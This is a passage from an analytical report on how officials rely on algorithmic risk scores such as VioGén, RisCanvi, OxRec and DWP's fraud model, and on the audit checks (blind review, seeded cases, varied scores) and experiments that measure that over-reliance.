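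Official interest in such tools has continued. FREOPP, a think tank, cites a 2026 issue brief by the federal Administration for Children and Families on using predictive risk models to improve child safety. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), a randomised trial covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, also supports giving staff a score, though its pattern of results differs from Colorado's. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, little change for others, and fewer later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities.

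In Northampton, decisions moved towards the score and outcomes improved, while in Colorado outcomes improved without that shift. The fall in later reports is some reason to think that Northampton's supervisors used the score well, although a child in foster care may also be less likely to be reported again.

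## Police, prison and probation risk scores in Spain and the Netherlands

The Allegheny researchers could recalculate the scores and see which ones were wrong. Outsiders studying the risk tools of Spain's police and Catalonia's prisons have mostly had to rely on how often officials leave a tool's rating unchanged. Dutch inspectors had much better access to a tool used by probation officers, and found that its software had been miscalculating the risk of reoffending since 2018.

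### VioGén and the 95% figure

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a current or former partner, a police officer goes through a form with her. In the version introduced in 2019, the officer marks 35 indicators, such as whether the man used a weapon, as present or absent. VioGén, a system the Interior Ministry launched in 2007, adds up the weighted answers and rates the risk of another assault as "unappreciated", low, medium, high or extreme. The woman's protection depends on this rating. Officers discreetly check on her from time to time at the lowest levels, and may guard her home or track the man's movements at the highest.

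Officers can raise a VioGén risk rating but not lower it, according to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms. Eticas reports that officers kept the automatic rating in 95% of cases and concludes that they are relying on the system instead of their own judgement.

Eticas credits the 95% figure to a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, so the decisions behind it date from 2014 or earlier. *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (Catanzaro, 2020) also attributes it to a 2014 study, but doesn't give the number of cases or the period covered. The ministry has since replaced the form, and the current rate may differ substantially from 95% in either direction.

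Even an up-to-date figure would be hard to interpret without knowing how many ratings were too low. Officers also cannot change a rating they think is too high, so the records show these cases as agreement.

The officer who reviews the rating also fills in the form used to produce it. An officer who believes a woman is in serious danger may mark a doubtful indicator as present, and then has no reason to change the rating, which matches the officer's view because the officer influenced it. Agreement rates also cannot reveal missing information, because an officer who fails to ask about a threat is unlikely to notice the omission later.

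### Low ratings followed by killings

In February 2018, a psychologist in Castellón went to the police about her husband's threats. She had recorded him saying, "We will all end up dead and me in jail." She said he had also slapped their six-year-old daughter. VioGén rated the risk as low, and the officer reported it as low. A judge then refused her request to stop him seeing the children, partly because of that rating. Seven months later, he killed both their daughters.

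The officer could have raised the rating, but Catanzaro does not report whether the officer considered doing so. The form may also have been unsuited to the judge's decision, because it estimated the risk of further violence by the man against his partner. Her lawyer says the ministry did not adapt it to cover the danger to children until after this case. A judge can therefore rely too heavily on a rating even if it is a reasonable estimate of the risk it was designed to measure.

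Critics also point to a leaked judicial document that *El Mundo* published in 2014. Of 15 women killed that year after reporting their attacker, 14 had one of the two lowest ratings. But about 94% of all active cases had those ratings in 2015, the earliest year in Eticas' figures, so most of the women killed would have had low ratings even if the tool was useful. If women with higher ratings were five times as likely to be killed, at least 14 of 15 victims would still come from the two lowest levels about one time in ten. Police protection could also increase the share of victims with low ratings by preventing killings among women with high ratings.

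Antonio Andrés Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised VioGén from the beginning, made a related argument to Catanzaro, that people should judge the system by how well it predicts new assaults, because killings are so rare. Juan José López Ossorio, who has long run VioGén, put the chance that a woman is killed after reporting at about one in 10,000. At that rate, neither a questionnaire nor an officer could reliably identify which woman will be killed.

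A 2017 study by López Ossorio's team found that VioGén predicted new assaults with an accuracy between 0.658 and 0.8, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable, but Eticas points out that most studies of VioGén come from people who helped develop it. The designers' reply also covers only the tool. It does not show whether officers notice when a woman with a low rating has described something alarming.

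The ministry's guide for officers, Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020 VPR5.0-H y VPER4.1* (2020), describes a risk assessment as a probabilistic estimate meant to help the professional decide. The British Home Office described its visa ratings in much the same way. Both descriptions cover the intended use of a rating, while the dispute is about how officials use it in practice.

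### Changes to VioGén in 2019 and 2025

In March 2019, the ministry added a second calculation for the risk of a lethal attack, which can raise the main rating automatically. It also began alerting judges and prosecutors to cases involving children at risk. According to López Ossorio, the number of high-risk cases almost doubled. The formula now makes some of the upward corrections that were previously left to officers. If the new calculation is accurate, this reduces the harm from an officer who never questions a rating. López Ossorio declined to explain how his team had built the calculation.

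A larger overhaul of VioGén followed in January 2025. By then, the system had more than 100,000 active cases, and about 85% of the women were rated at little risk, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Spain in English (2025) reports that the new version, VioGén 2, has no "no risk" category and requires police to enter more detailed information about victims. The ministry called the overhaul a scheduled update and credited the system with reducing repeat violence.

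Removing the bottom category should help, because an officer or judge may take "no risk" as a reason to look no further into a case, although the rating never meant that. Under the earlier rules, women in the low category were also due a new assessment every 60 days, so those who move up from "no risk" may get more regular attention. But the change does not make it easier for officers to see when a low rating is wrong. The ministry does not appear to have published how often officers have raised ratings since the overhaul.

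### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

Catalonia's prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend. Andrés Pueyo, who helped design it, told Euronews (2024) that it scores each inmate on 43 factors, including education, history of violence and addiction. Staff interview inmates every six months and enter the information. More than 100 validators review it, and each inmate receives a green, yellow or red rating.

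Prison professionals make the final assessment and can disagree with RisCanvi. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that their evaluations seem to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. Eticas interprets this as people accepting the result by default.

Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, writes that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient (Castillo Ocaranza's research profile). If staff would be stricter on their own but nearly always end up agreeing with the tool, it has probably influenced them. But if the difference in leniency rarely amounts to a whole risk category, staff could agree with nearly every rating without deferring to the tool.

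RisCanvi's best-known failure involved a reassessment that staff did not carry out. In March 2024, an inmate killed a cook at Mas d'Enric prison. Staff had assessed him with RisCanvi 14 times since 2016, according to Catalan News' *Mas d'Enric prison broke recidivism protocol for inmate who killed staff member* (2024). But they did not reassess him after he punched another inmate in October 2023, because the prison's treatment board did not consider the incident critical. An agreement rate covers only completed assessments, so it would not reflect the missed one.

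The Catalan justice department has defended RisCanvi by citing an external audit it commissioned in 2023. According to Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents*, the audit concluded that the tool had "a robust predictive capacity" comparable to that of similar instruments abroad. As with the evidence on VioGén, this doesn't show whether staff catch the tool's mistakes.

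### The faults in the Dutch OxRec tool

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and judges on people suspected or convicted of crimes. For each person, a probation officer looks at matters such as housing, work and attitude, then enters 13 characteristics into OxRec, a formula developed at Oxford University. OxRec gives the probability of reoffending within one or two years and a category of low, medium or high. The service used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

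The Dutch justice inspectorate examined the tool between January and October 2025 and published its findings in Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* in February 2026. Inspectors found three faults in the service's software:

- Programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, so OxRec underestimated the risk for prisoners and overestimated it for everyone else.
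- The software treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners. Because of the swap, this had no further effect.
- In the calculation of general reoffending, the weight for drug problems was 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made the risk look too low.

The program code and its version history showed that all three had been present since the service introduced OxRec in 2018. The service had also left out severe mental illness, so the formula treated everyone as if they had none. The weights came from data on Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009.

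Inspectors estimated the combined effect by running about 2.9 million possible combinations of answers through both the correct formula and the service's version. The service's version never gave exactly the right probability. For general reoffending, it put 14.4% of the combinations in too low a risk category and 6.7% in too high a category. For violent reoffending, it put about 6% in the wrong category.

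The inspectorate's summary describes the 21% total as a share of cases, which is misleading because the simulation gave every possible combination equal weight, including ones that probation officers rarely or never see. The true share of people put in the wrong category could be much higher or lower.

### Why staff and managers missed the faults

Probation officers' final judgement matched OxRec's result 78% of the time. This agreement rate doesn't show whether staff caught the tool's errors. The 22% of disagreements is close to the 21% of categories that were wrong, but staff could have overridden all of the wrong categories or none of them and still produced the same rate.

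The service also used three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, and inspectors found no faults in how the software calculated the scores. Staff agreed with those tools 82.1% of the time, only four points more than with the faulty tool, so a manager watching these figures would have had little reason to suspect a fault. The rates are only roughly comparable, because staff receive about six months of special training to assess men in this group.

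An individual Dutch probation officer had almost no chance of spotting the errors in OxRec's scores. Screeners in Allegheny County could open the records and find an earlier referral that the tool had missed, but the Dutch officers saw correct answers on the screen because the mistake was in the arithmetic. Where OxRec underestimated the risk of general reoffending, its score was too low by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and nobody can tell from a file that a 34% risk should be 39%. The software did not show how much each answer had contributed to the score, and staff often never learn whether the person reoffended.

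The service's training also discouraged doubt. In an internal podcast, staff heard that their own judgement without OxRec was about as reliable as tossing a coin. The software prompted officers for a final judgement immediately after displaying the result, which inspectors thought could lead to anchoring. Officers who disagreed with the result had to give reasons. Inspectors interviewed five officers. Some said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment and sometimes settled doubtful cases. Others said they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from the tool.

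Since staff could hardly have caught these faults, the main failure was in the service's technical checks. OxRec's developer had tested the model on 15,401 Dutch cases before the launch, but that test could not reveal mistakes in the software the service built afterwards. The service did too little software testing and never validated the tool again, and no single person or body was responsible for the tool. OxRec's formula was public, so a programmer could have found the swap by calculating a few invented cases by hand and comparing the results with the software's.

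In 2020, the service also missed an opportunity to find the software faults. The law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score might act as a substitute for ethnicity. The service replied that it did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed the probabilities by only 0–2% on average. The responsible minister, Dekker (2020), told Parliament that the score reflected socio-economic status. Neither reply gave evidence that the score was not a substitute for ethnicity. Van Dijck's concern was separate from the software faults, but rerunning the calculations to investigate it might well have exposed them. The Dutch justice ministry has since told Parliament that the service is looking into possible discrimination (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026).

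Inspectors recommended fixing the faults as soon as possible and suspending OxRec if that would take long. The service warned that a suspension would seriously disrupt its work, but later paused the tool. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid wants to bring it back once the improvements are complete, because responsible use makes the advice more efficient and consistent. Consistency is a benefit if the formula is right, but because the formulas were swapped, the service consistently used the wrong one for anyone who had spent six months or more in prison.

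### What outside auditors could and could not obtain

The Spanish ministry never took up Eticas's offer of a free, confidential audit of VioGén. The government also refused to open the algorithm to outside audit and had not released comprehensive data on its effectiveness, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

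Eticas instead used interviews and public records of 1,000 women killed by partners or former partners. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that 80% of the women interviewed described problems with VioGén and that only 35% knew their risk score. This is useful evidence about how the system treats people, particularly because a woman who doesn't know her score cannot challenge it. But Eticas worked with an organisation that supports survivors, so the women interviewed may not be typical. The homicide records include only the worst outcomes, so they cannot show how often officers were right to leave a low score unchanged.

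Eticas also had to audit RisCanvi from outside. Its auditors called the exact calculations "opaque" and found that frontline staff were confused about how the tool reached its final risk rating, according to Euronews. Staff who don't understand a rating will struggle to judge when to depart from it, but this finding doesn't measure how many wrong ratings they accept.

To measure that, auditors would have needed a sample of all cases showing the tool's original rating, the official's final rating and the information available at the time, plus an independent way to tell which ratings were wrong. The Dutch inspectors came closest, with access to the source code, the training material and the agreement rate, but they did not investigate how the wrong scores had affected the service's advice or the courts' decisions.

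The probation service may still be able to find out whether the software fault influenced staff. If it kept the answers that staff entered, it could recalculate past scores and identify the people whose displayed category was wrong. It could then take people with the same correct category and compare the final judgements on those who were shown that category with the judgements on those who were shown a lower one. If staff gave the second group lower ratings, the fault had probably influenced them. The groups would still need to be similar in other ways, because the swapped formulas affected prisoners and non-prisoners differently.

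## What different assurance checks can and cannot detect

Dutch inspectors found the faults in OxRec by testing the software. An office has to test staff decisions to learn whether staff follow wrong scores. Managers can do this in five main ways: review only the overrides, review a random sample of all decisions, ask a colleague to decide some cases again blind, plant test cases, or vary the score that staff see.

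| Check | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Review of overrides | Right scores that staff wrongly rejected | Wrong scores that staff followed |
| Random sampling | Any kind of mistake that the checker recognises | Mistakes that the checker also makes |
| Blind review | Mistakes that a fresh reader would not make | Whether the score caused them |
| Seeded cases | How often staff follow scores known to be wrong | How staff handle real cases unlike the tests |
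| Varied or withheld scores | Whether the score changes decisions | Which decision was right |

### Three ways to check Croydon's green applications

Overrides are easy to review because a computer can find them by comparing scores with decisions. Such review is also standard. In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to log every override and the reasons for it. One drawback is that the check delays only some people, such as Croydon's red-rated applicants whose officers wanted to grant the visa.

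Decisions that never reach a manager are the bigger problem. Croydon's officers granted 13,066 green visit applications in January and February 2017. Nobody knows how many they should have refused, but if it was 2%, they wrongly granted 261. Managers had to check the 3,614 decisions that departed from the rating, which would include none of those 261. Even careful managers could find a wrongly granted green application only if something else, such as an adverse immigration record, had triggered a check.

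Suppose managers also read a random 10% of the green-rated cases that were granted. They would open about 1,307 files, of which about 26 should have been refusals. Assume that a manager who can see the green rating and the officer's decision notices 30% of these mistakes, while a blind checker, who sees neither, notices 90%.

| Check | Files read | Wrong grants in those files | Wrong grants found | Reported error rate for granted greens |
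|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departures from the rating | 3,614 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 10% sample, rating visible | 1,307 | 26 | 8 | 0.6% |
| 10% sample, blind | 1,307 | 26 | 24 | 1.8% |

A manager who could see the rating would report an error rate of 0.6% when the true rate was 2%. That is arguably worse than having no figure, because the office could cite a random sample as proof that its decisions were sound.

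The sample would have given each of Croydon's five managers about six more files a day, on top of the 17 or 18 compulsory checks they already had. Managers would also have had to choose the files before the office returned the applicants' documents, since officers kept no copies for green applications they granted. Under the scheme Bolt inspected, random reviews took place after the applicant had heard the result. This avoids delay, but a manager who then finds a wrong grant may be too late to prevent the trip.

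### How many files to read

An office that cannot afford a 10% sample can work out the smallest one likely to expose a problem. Let $e$ be the share of decisions with a mistake that the checker would recognise. The chance that a randomly chosen file has no such mistake is $1-e$, so the chance of finding none in $n$ files is $(1-e)^n$. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the office needs to bring that down to 5%:

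$$(1-e)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-e)}$$

For the same batch of Croydon files, with an error rate of 2%, a perfect checker would need a sample of $n = 149$. A checker who notices only 30% of the mistakes would find them at a rate of 0.6% and need a sample of 498. The blind checker in the example would need 165, so hiding the rating reduces the reading by about two thirds.

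In Croydon, checking 149 files over two months would have meant fewer than four a day for the whole office. Checking that many for a single officer would take much longer. Under the minimum for non-complex visa applications that inspectors described in 2026, a reviewer reads a quarter of one day's decisions each month. For an officer who decides 80 cases a day, that is 20 files a month, so reaching 149 would take more than seven months.

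A sample of this size can show that mistakes exist, but only roughly how common they are. Even the blind checker's 24 mistakes in 1,307 files would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 2.6%.

Checkers also make mistakes. About 1,281 of the sampled grants were right. If the blind checker wrongly refused 3% of those, that would add 38 disagreements to the 24 real mistakes, so most of the disputed decisions would have been correct. The office needs a third person to settle each disagreement, preferably someone who doesn't know which reader saw the rating.

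### Blind checking in forensic science

The catch rates of 30% and 90% are invented, but forensic scientists have studied what happens when a checker knows the first answer. After a firearms examiner decides whether a bullet came from a particular gun, a colleague may repeat the comparison, often knowing the first conclusion. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, report that only one study has tested how this knowledge affects the result in firearms work. In that study, the odds that the second examiner disagreed were five times as high when that examiner did not know the first conclusion. If examiners who knew the first conclusion disagreed in 1% of cases, those who did not would disagree in nearly 5%.

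The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status. Similarly, Bolt found that visa managers in Croydon and Istanbul worried that officers on temporary promotion might be reluctant to challenge their colleagues. Blind checkers feel less of this pressure because they don't know what their colleague decided.

The firearms study is evidence that knowing the first conclusion discourages disagreement. But it used real casework in which nobody knew the right answers, so it can't show how many of the extra disagreements under blind checking corrected a mistake. Scurich and Albright nevertheless call non-blind checking worse than ineffective, because it gives the impression that two people reached the same conclusion independently, and they want laboratories to abandon it. Abandoning it would go too far for an office checking files, where a checker who knows the first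 decision can still catch plain oversights. For example, the Croydon manager knew that the officer had refused the application and still found the spouse's earlier visits.

Background information can lead experts to contradict themselves. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint experts, each of whom had matched a pair of prints in a real criminal case in 2000. About five years later, a colleague gave each expert that pair again and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings, which implied that the prints did not match. The experts were also told to ignore this background. Only one found a match again. Three said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

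Five experts is a tiny sample, and Dror and colleagues did not have anyone re-examine an old pair without the misleading story, so some of the experts might have changed their minds anyway. A rough calculation suggests this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, the examiners who took a retest had wrongly ruled out a true match in 8.8% of comparisons the first time. At that rate, three or more of five experts would make that error less than 1% of the time, although the prints in Dror's test may have been harder than average.

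The typical effect is probably smaller than four in five. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes another experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. A green rating is also a weaker hint than a famous mistake by the FBI, but it too gives the checker a reason to expect one answer before opening the file.

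Blind checkers also miss mistakes. The repeatability study estimates that a blind second examiner would contradict 81% of wrong exclusions. With a catch rate of 81% instead of 90%, the blind checker in the Croydon example would find 21 of the 26 mistakes. The rate may be lower in a visa office. It was high among fingerprint examiners partly because a few of them made a disproportionate share of the mistakes, so a randomly chosen colleague was likely to be more accurate. If every visa officer has had the same poor training, a second officer will miss more.

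When examiners in the same study saw the prints again months later, they did not repeat about 70% of their false exclusions. A small office with no spare colleague could run a similar check by giving officers some of their old files with the rating removed. This would mostly reveal careless or borderline decisions, since an officer who consistently misunderstands a rule would repeat the mistake.

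### Whether a blind checker knows too little

Blind review takes as much work as deciding the case a second time. At Croydon's benchmark of 75 green applications a day, the 10% sample would take one officer about 17 days. Someone would also have to remove the rating from the officers' notes, because many notes stated that the application was "Streamed Green".

Thompson modelled how a forensic examiner's decision affects a verdict. He found that irrelevant information can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person if it makes the examiner more willing to declare a match. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* cites his analysis in reply to a persistent and more serious objection to hiding background information from examiners, which is that people decide better with more information.

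The objection has more force for risk scores. A confession doesn't change a fingerprint's ridge pattern, and a court can consider it separately. But an accurate score may include relevant information that isn't in the file, such as how often similar applicants have overstayed, so a blind checker who disagrees with an officer may simply know less. That is a good reason to re-examine the case before counting a disagreement as a mistake, but it doesn't justify showing every checker the score, because then nobody could tell whether the rest of the file supports the decision.

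### Benefit checks that mix flagged and random cases

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) hides the score from the official who makes the original decision. People waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for some of the money early. A machine learning model picks out requests with a high risk of fraud, and an official then approves or declines each one. According to DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff receive a mix of high-risk and randomly chosen requests with no risk rating, and DWP does not tell them that a model sent the request.

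DWP reports that in 2024–25 the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. It calculated this by comparing staff's decisions on flagged requests with their decisions on randomly selected ones. Staff cannot see which requests the model flagged, so a difference in their decisions is much better evidence that the requests themselves differ than it would be if staff saw a rating. A visible rating might lead them to decline more of the flagged requests, which would make the model look better than it was. The Home Office had this problem when it judged its visa tool by how often officers agreed with it.

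Random cases also give the department a chance to find fraud that the model missed. But the threefold ratio doesn't show how many honest people the model flags. The ratio would be the same if staff declined 2% of random requests and 6% of flagged ones, or 20% and 60%. In the first example, staff would find nothing wrong with 94% of the people the model flagged.

A separate DWP fairness assessment, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), illustrates what this design can uncover. The model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff declined flagged requests from the two groups at equivalent rates. It also flagged people in some age groups more often than those aged 35 to 44, even though staff were less likely to decline flagged requests from those groups. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected and decided to retrain it. If staff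 had seen a high-risk rating, they might have declined more of these requests, which could have hidden the fault.

Staff may still guess how a referral was selected. If only one in 20 is random, for example, an official who assumes every referral was flagged as high-risk will usually be right. The mixture would need enough random cases to make that guess unreliable.

Hiding the rating also does nothing about mistakes that the model and staff share. DWP trained the model on the outcomes of earlier requests, which presumably include decisions by staff. If staff had wrongly distrusted a certain type of claimant, the model could learn to flag those people, and staff would go on declining them. Their agreement would then look like success. To detect this, DWP would need people outside the team to re-examine some declined requests.

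The random checks also disadvantage honest claimants. Flagged requests that staff approved took a median of one day longer to pay than requests approved automatically. People selected at random presumably wait about as long, even though their requests didn't look suspicious. A day's delay is a small drawback compared with the benefit of finding a discriminatory model, but it matters to people who need the money for bills.

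### Seeded cases and airport screening

Airport security has long used seeded cases. Screeners watch X-ray images of passengers' bags, and software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. The screener then gets a message that it was a test, whether or not they reported the threat. Real bombs are far too rare to show how often a screener would miss one, but planted images can show this within months, and they delay passengers by little more than a few seconds.

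A visa office could test for over-reliance by creating applications with forged bank statements and giving them green ratings. Because the right answer is known in advance, the share that officers grant is the over-reliance rate. If officers granted 15 out of 50, the rate would be 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 43%. Officers could also learn the result immediately, whereas Bolt found that managers often corrected minor errors without telling the officer. One officer who had never received feedback assumed from this that every decision had been right.

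Regulators have not made this kind of test routine. In its audit toolkit, the ICO expects a log of overrides but lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option to consider.

The main difficulty is making the tests realistic. Firearms examiners usually have an error rate of 1% or less on tests from a major provider, whose president has admitted that there is commercial pressure to make them easier. In a 2023 test, none of the four bullets came from the gun that examiners were comparing them with. Scurich and Albright calculate that examiners wrongly declared a match in 19% of comparisons, excluding one bullet that was easy to rule out. Some had assumed that at least one bullet must match. Neither figure is the error rate in real cases, because both depend on how hard the test was and what examiners expected.

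A manager who is judged on the results has a similar reason to plant obvious forgeries. It would be better for an outside inspector to build the test cases from real files in which a mistake later came to light. Some of the planted scores should also be right. Officers who learn that every test case is a bad application with a green rating may start refusing honest applicants to be safe, and the office would record the change as an improvement.

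Testing staff without warning also raises questions of consent. Dror and colleagues had their experts agree in writing, a few months in advance, to a hidden test sometime in the next 12 months. Public bodies could likewise tell staff that tests will happen but not when. They would also need to stop a planted case before it had real consequences, so that a fictional report of child abuse didn't send an investigator to someone's home or delay help for a real child.

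### Why an error rate does not prove bias

If Croydon had carried out the blind review and found the 24 wrong grants, the review alone would not have shown why the officers made them. They might have trusted the green rating too much, but they might equally have been rushed or misunderstood a rule, and made the same mistakes without any rating. The error rate can also be low when bias is severe, because an officer who grants every green application without reading it makes only as many mistakes as the tool does.

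A better test is to show different scores on the same file and compare the decisions. If two similar groups of officers read identical applications, one group with a green rating and the other with none, the rating is the only systematic difference between them. The effect of a wrong score is then

$$P(\text{wrong decision} \mid \text{wrong score shown}) - P(\text{wrong decision} \mid \text{no score shown})$$

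A panel might agree that the office should have refused 100 archived applications. If officers who see a green rating grant 40 of them and officers who see no rating grant 25, the over-reliance rate is 40%, but only 15 percentage points are due to the rating. The other 25 points come from problems the office would still have without the tool.

Old files are the safest material for this test because nobody's visa depends on the result. But officers know they are taking part in an exercise and may read more carefully than usual. Testing real decisions avoids this problem but affects real people. Hiding the score at random, as Dane County did, is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the score helps. Deliberately showing wrong scores is much harder to defend.

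### The college admissions experiment

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes an admissions experiment at an American university in which researchers varied real scores without inventing wrong ones. They built two models in the same way, except that they trained one on applications from a single year and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants (73%). Admissions officers did not know which model had produced the score they saw.

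For each applicant on whom the models disagreed, write $Y(H)$ for the decision if officers see the higher score and $Y(L)$ for the decision if they see the lower one, with 1 for admission and 0 for rejection. The measure of influence is the average of

$$Y(H) - Y(L)$$

Nobody can observe the decisions the same applicant would receive under both the higher and the lower score, but random assignment lets researchers estimate the average difference. Officers admitted about 4.4% of applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points had a standard error of 0.33, so chance could easily explain it.

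Yet applicants with higher displayed scores were much more likely to be admitted. The experiment suggests that officers and models mostly reached similar conclusions from the same applications, but an auditor who looked only at scores and admissions might have concluded that officers were following the scores.

The researchers write that their data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. Because few of these applicants got in, even a one-point effect would matter to an applicant. An increase from 4.0% to 5.0% would improve the chance of admission by a quarter. The result is therefore good evidence against heavy reliance on the score, but not against a moderate influence.

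The results by size of disagreement also appear to contain an error. When the first model's score was three points higher than the second's, officers admitted 5.3% of applicants if they saw the higher score and 1.6% if they saw the lower one. The paper lists this as a negative effect, although by its own definition it is positive. The other estimates for applicants who scored higher on the first model seem to have the wrong sign too. Correcting the signs makes the evidence for no influence slightly less clear-cut, but it does not produce a consistent pattern. Larger gaps do not always have larger effects, and applicants whose scores differed by five points were admitted more often when officers saw the lower score.

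This design gives staff nothing extra to read. It mainly requires building a second model and recording both scores. The researchers argue that it would have been unethical to score some applicants with a model they knew to be worse, but neither of their models was clearly inferior. They acknowledge that the experiment had real consequences for applicants who got the less favourable score. A public body would also have to explain to a refused applicant why the score the official saw had been chosen at random.

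### Outcomes that nobody can observe

All of these checks except the comparison of decisions under different scores need a standard for what counts as a mistake. Later outcomes are an incomplete standard because nobody can observe how a refused visitor or a jailed defendant would have behaved if admitted or released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

The missing outcomes can leave an office knowing very little about how often red applicants would break visa conditions. Croydon granted 3,120 red applications and refused 3,301. Suppose that 5% of the people who got a visa, or 156, later broke its conditions. The true rate for all red applicants could then be anywhere from 2.4%, if none of the refused applicants would have done so, to 54%, if all of them would have. Studying the granted applications more closely does not narrow this range without some assumption about the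 people who were refused.

Some offices avoid the problem by treating the decision as the outcome. DWP counts a referral as correct if the official declines the request. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports roughly 7,000 such refusals over three years. Any honest people among those refused would have raised the model's measured success. Adding random cases helps DWP learn about people the model did not flag, but it doesn't show what would have happened if staff had paid the people they declined.

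In other services, the decision changes the outcome. If police guard a woman whom a tool rated at high risk and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. Counting every such case as a false alarm would count successful protection as the tool's error.

Blind review partly avoids this problem by comparing an official's decision with the one a careful reader would make on the same evidence, rather than with the later outcome. That is often a fairer standard, because the official could not have known the future. But it cannot show whether the careful reader's own suspicions are justified. For example, a whole office might believe that self-employed applicants tend to overstay, refuse most of them, and never see anything to contradict that belief.

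The only direct way to test such a belief is to approve some of these people anyway. Suppose Croydon had granted visas to 149 applicants chosen at random from those it was about to refuse. If all of them had left on time, Croydon would have had good evidence that fewer than 2% of the applicants it was about to refuse would overstay. Such a test might be acceptable for short visits, if the law allowed officers to grant visas to people they thought did not qualify. It would be indefensible to run the same test on a child whom staff believed to be in danger.

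## Tested changes to the reviewer's task

An office that finds its reviewers following wrong scores can improve the tool or change how reviewers work with it. Researchers have tested several such changes: asking people to decide before they see the advice, showing them explanations or confidence levels, training them, holding them accountable and giving them more time. Most participants were students or online workers.

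### Deciding before seeing the score

A reviewer who decides first has to read the evidence without the score in mind. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design and two related ones with 199 online workers in the United States. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the meals it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

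Some participants worked without the AI, and some saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The other three designs, which Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing functions, aimed to make people think first. Participants made their own choice and could revise it after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

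| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but they still did much worse on these meals than people without AI. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

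These figures pool the three designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them, so the experiment doesn't show how much deciding first contributed by itself. They cite an earlier study of loan defaults in which people did better when they made their own decision before seeing the recommendation.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate suggestion (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, but these differences were not significant. Across the experiment, people who rated the system higher for trust and preference did worse when the AI was wrong. An office that chose the design its staff liked best could therefore end up with more over-reliance.

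Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing mainly helped people who already liked thinking hard. They split participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised success on the full task from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this measure. Among the rest, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant.

That conclusion is weaker for the simpler question of which ingredient to remove. On that question, success rose significantly in both groups, from 8% to 29% in the first and from 9% to 26% in the second. The people who enjoyed mental effort were the ones who trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the immediate suggestion.

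Deciding first also gives a public body a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the score. An auditor could use it to count how often reviewers changed a correct decision to match a wrong score. The record would be of little use if busy staff entered a token first answer and waited for the score.

### Explanations and confidence levels

Showing reviewers the reasons for a score might help them notice when those reasons are bad, but in the meal experiment an explanation was far from enough. It listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and estimated how much each replacement would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. People who saw it found the right ingredient on only 8% of the meals where the AI was wrong. No group saw the suggestion without an explanation, so the experiment does not show whether the explanation helped or made things worse.

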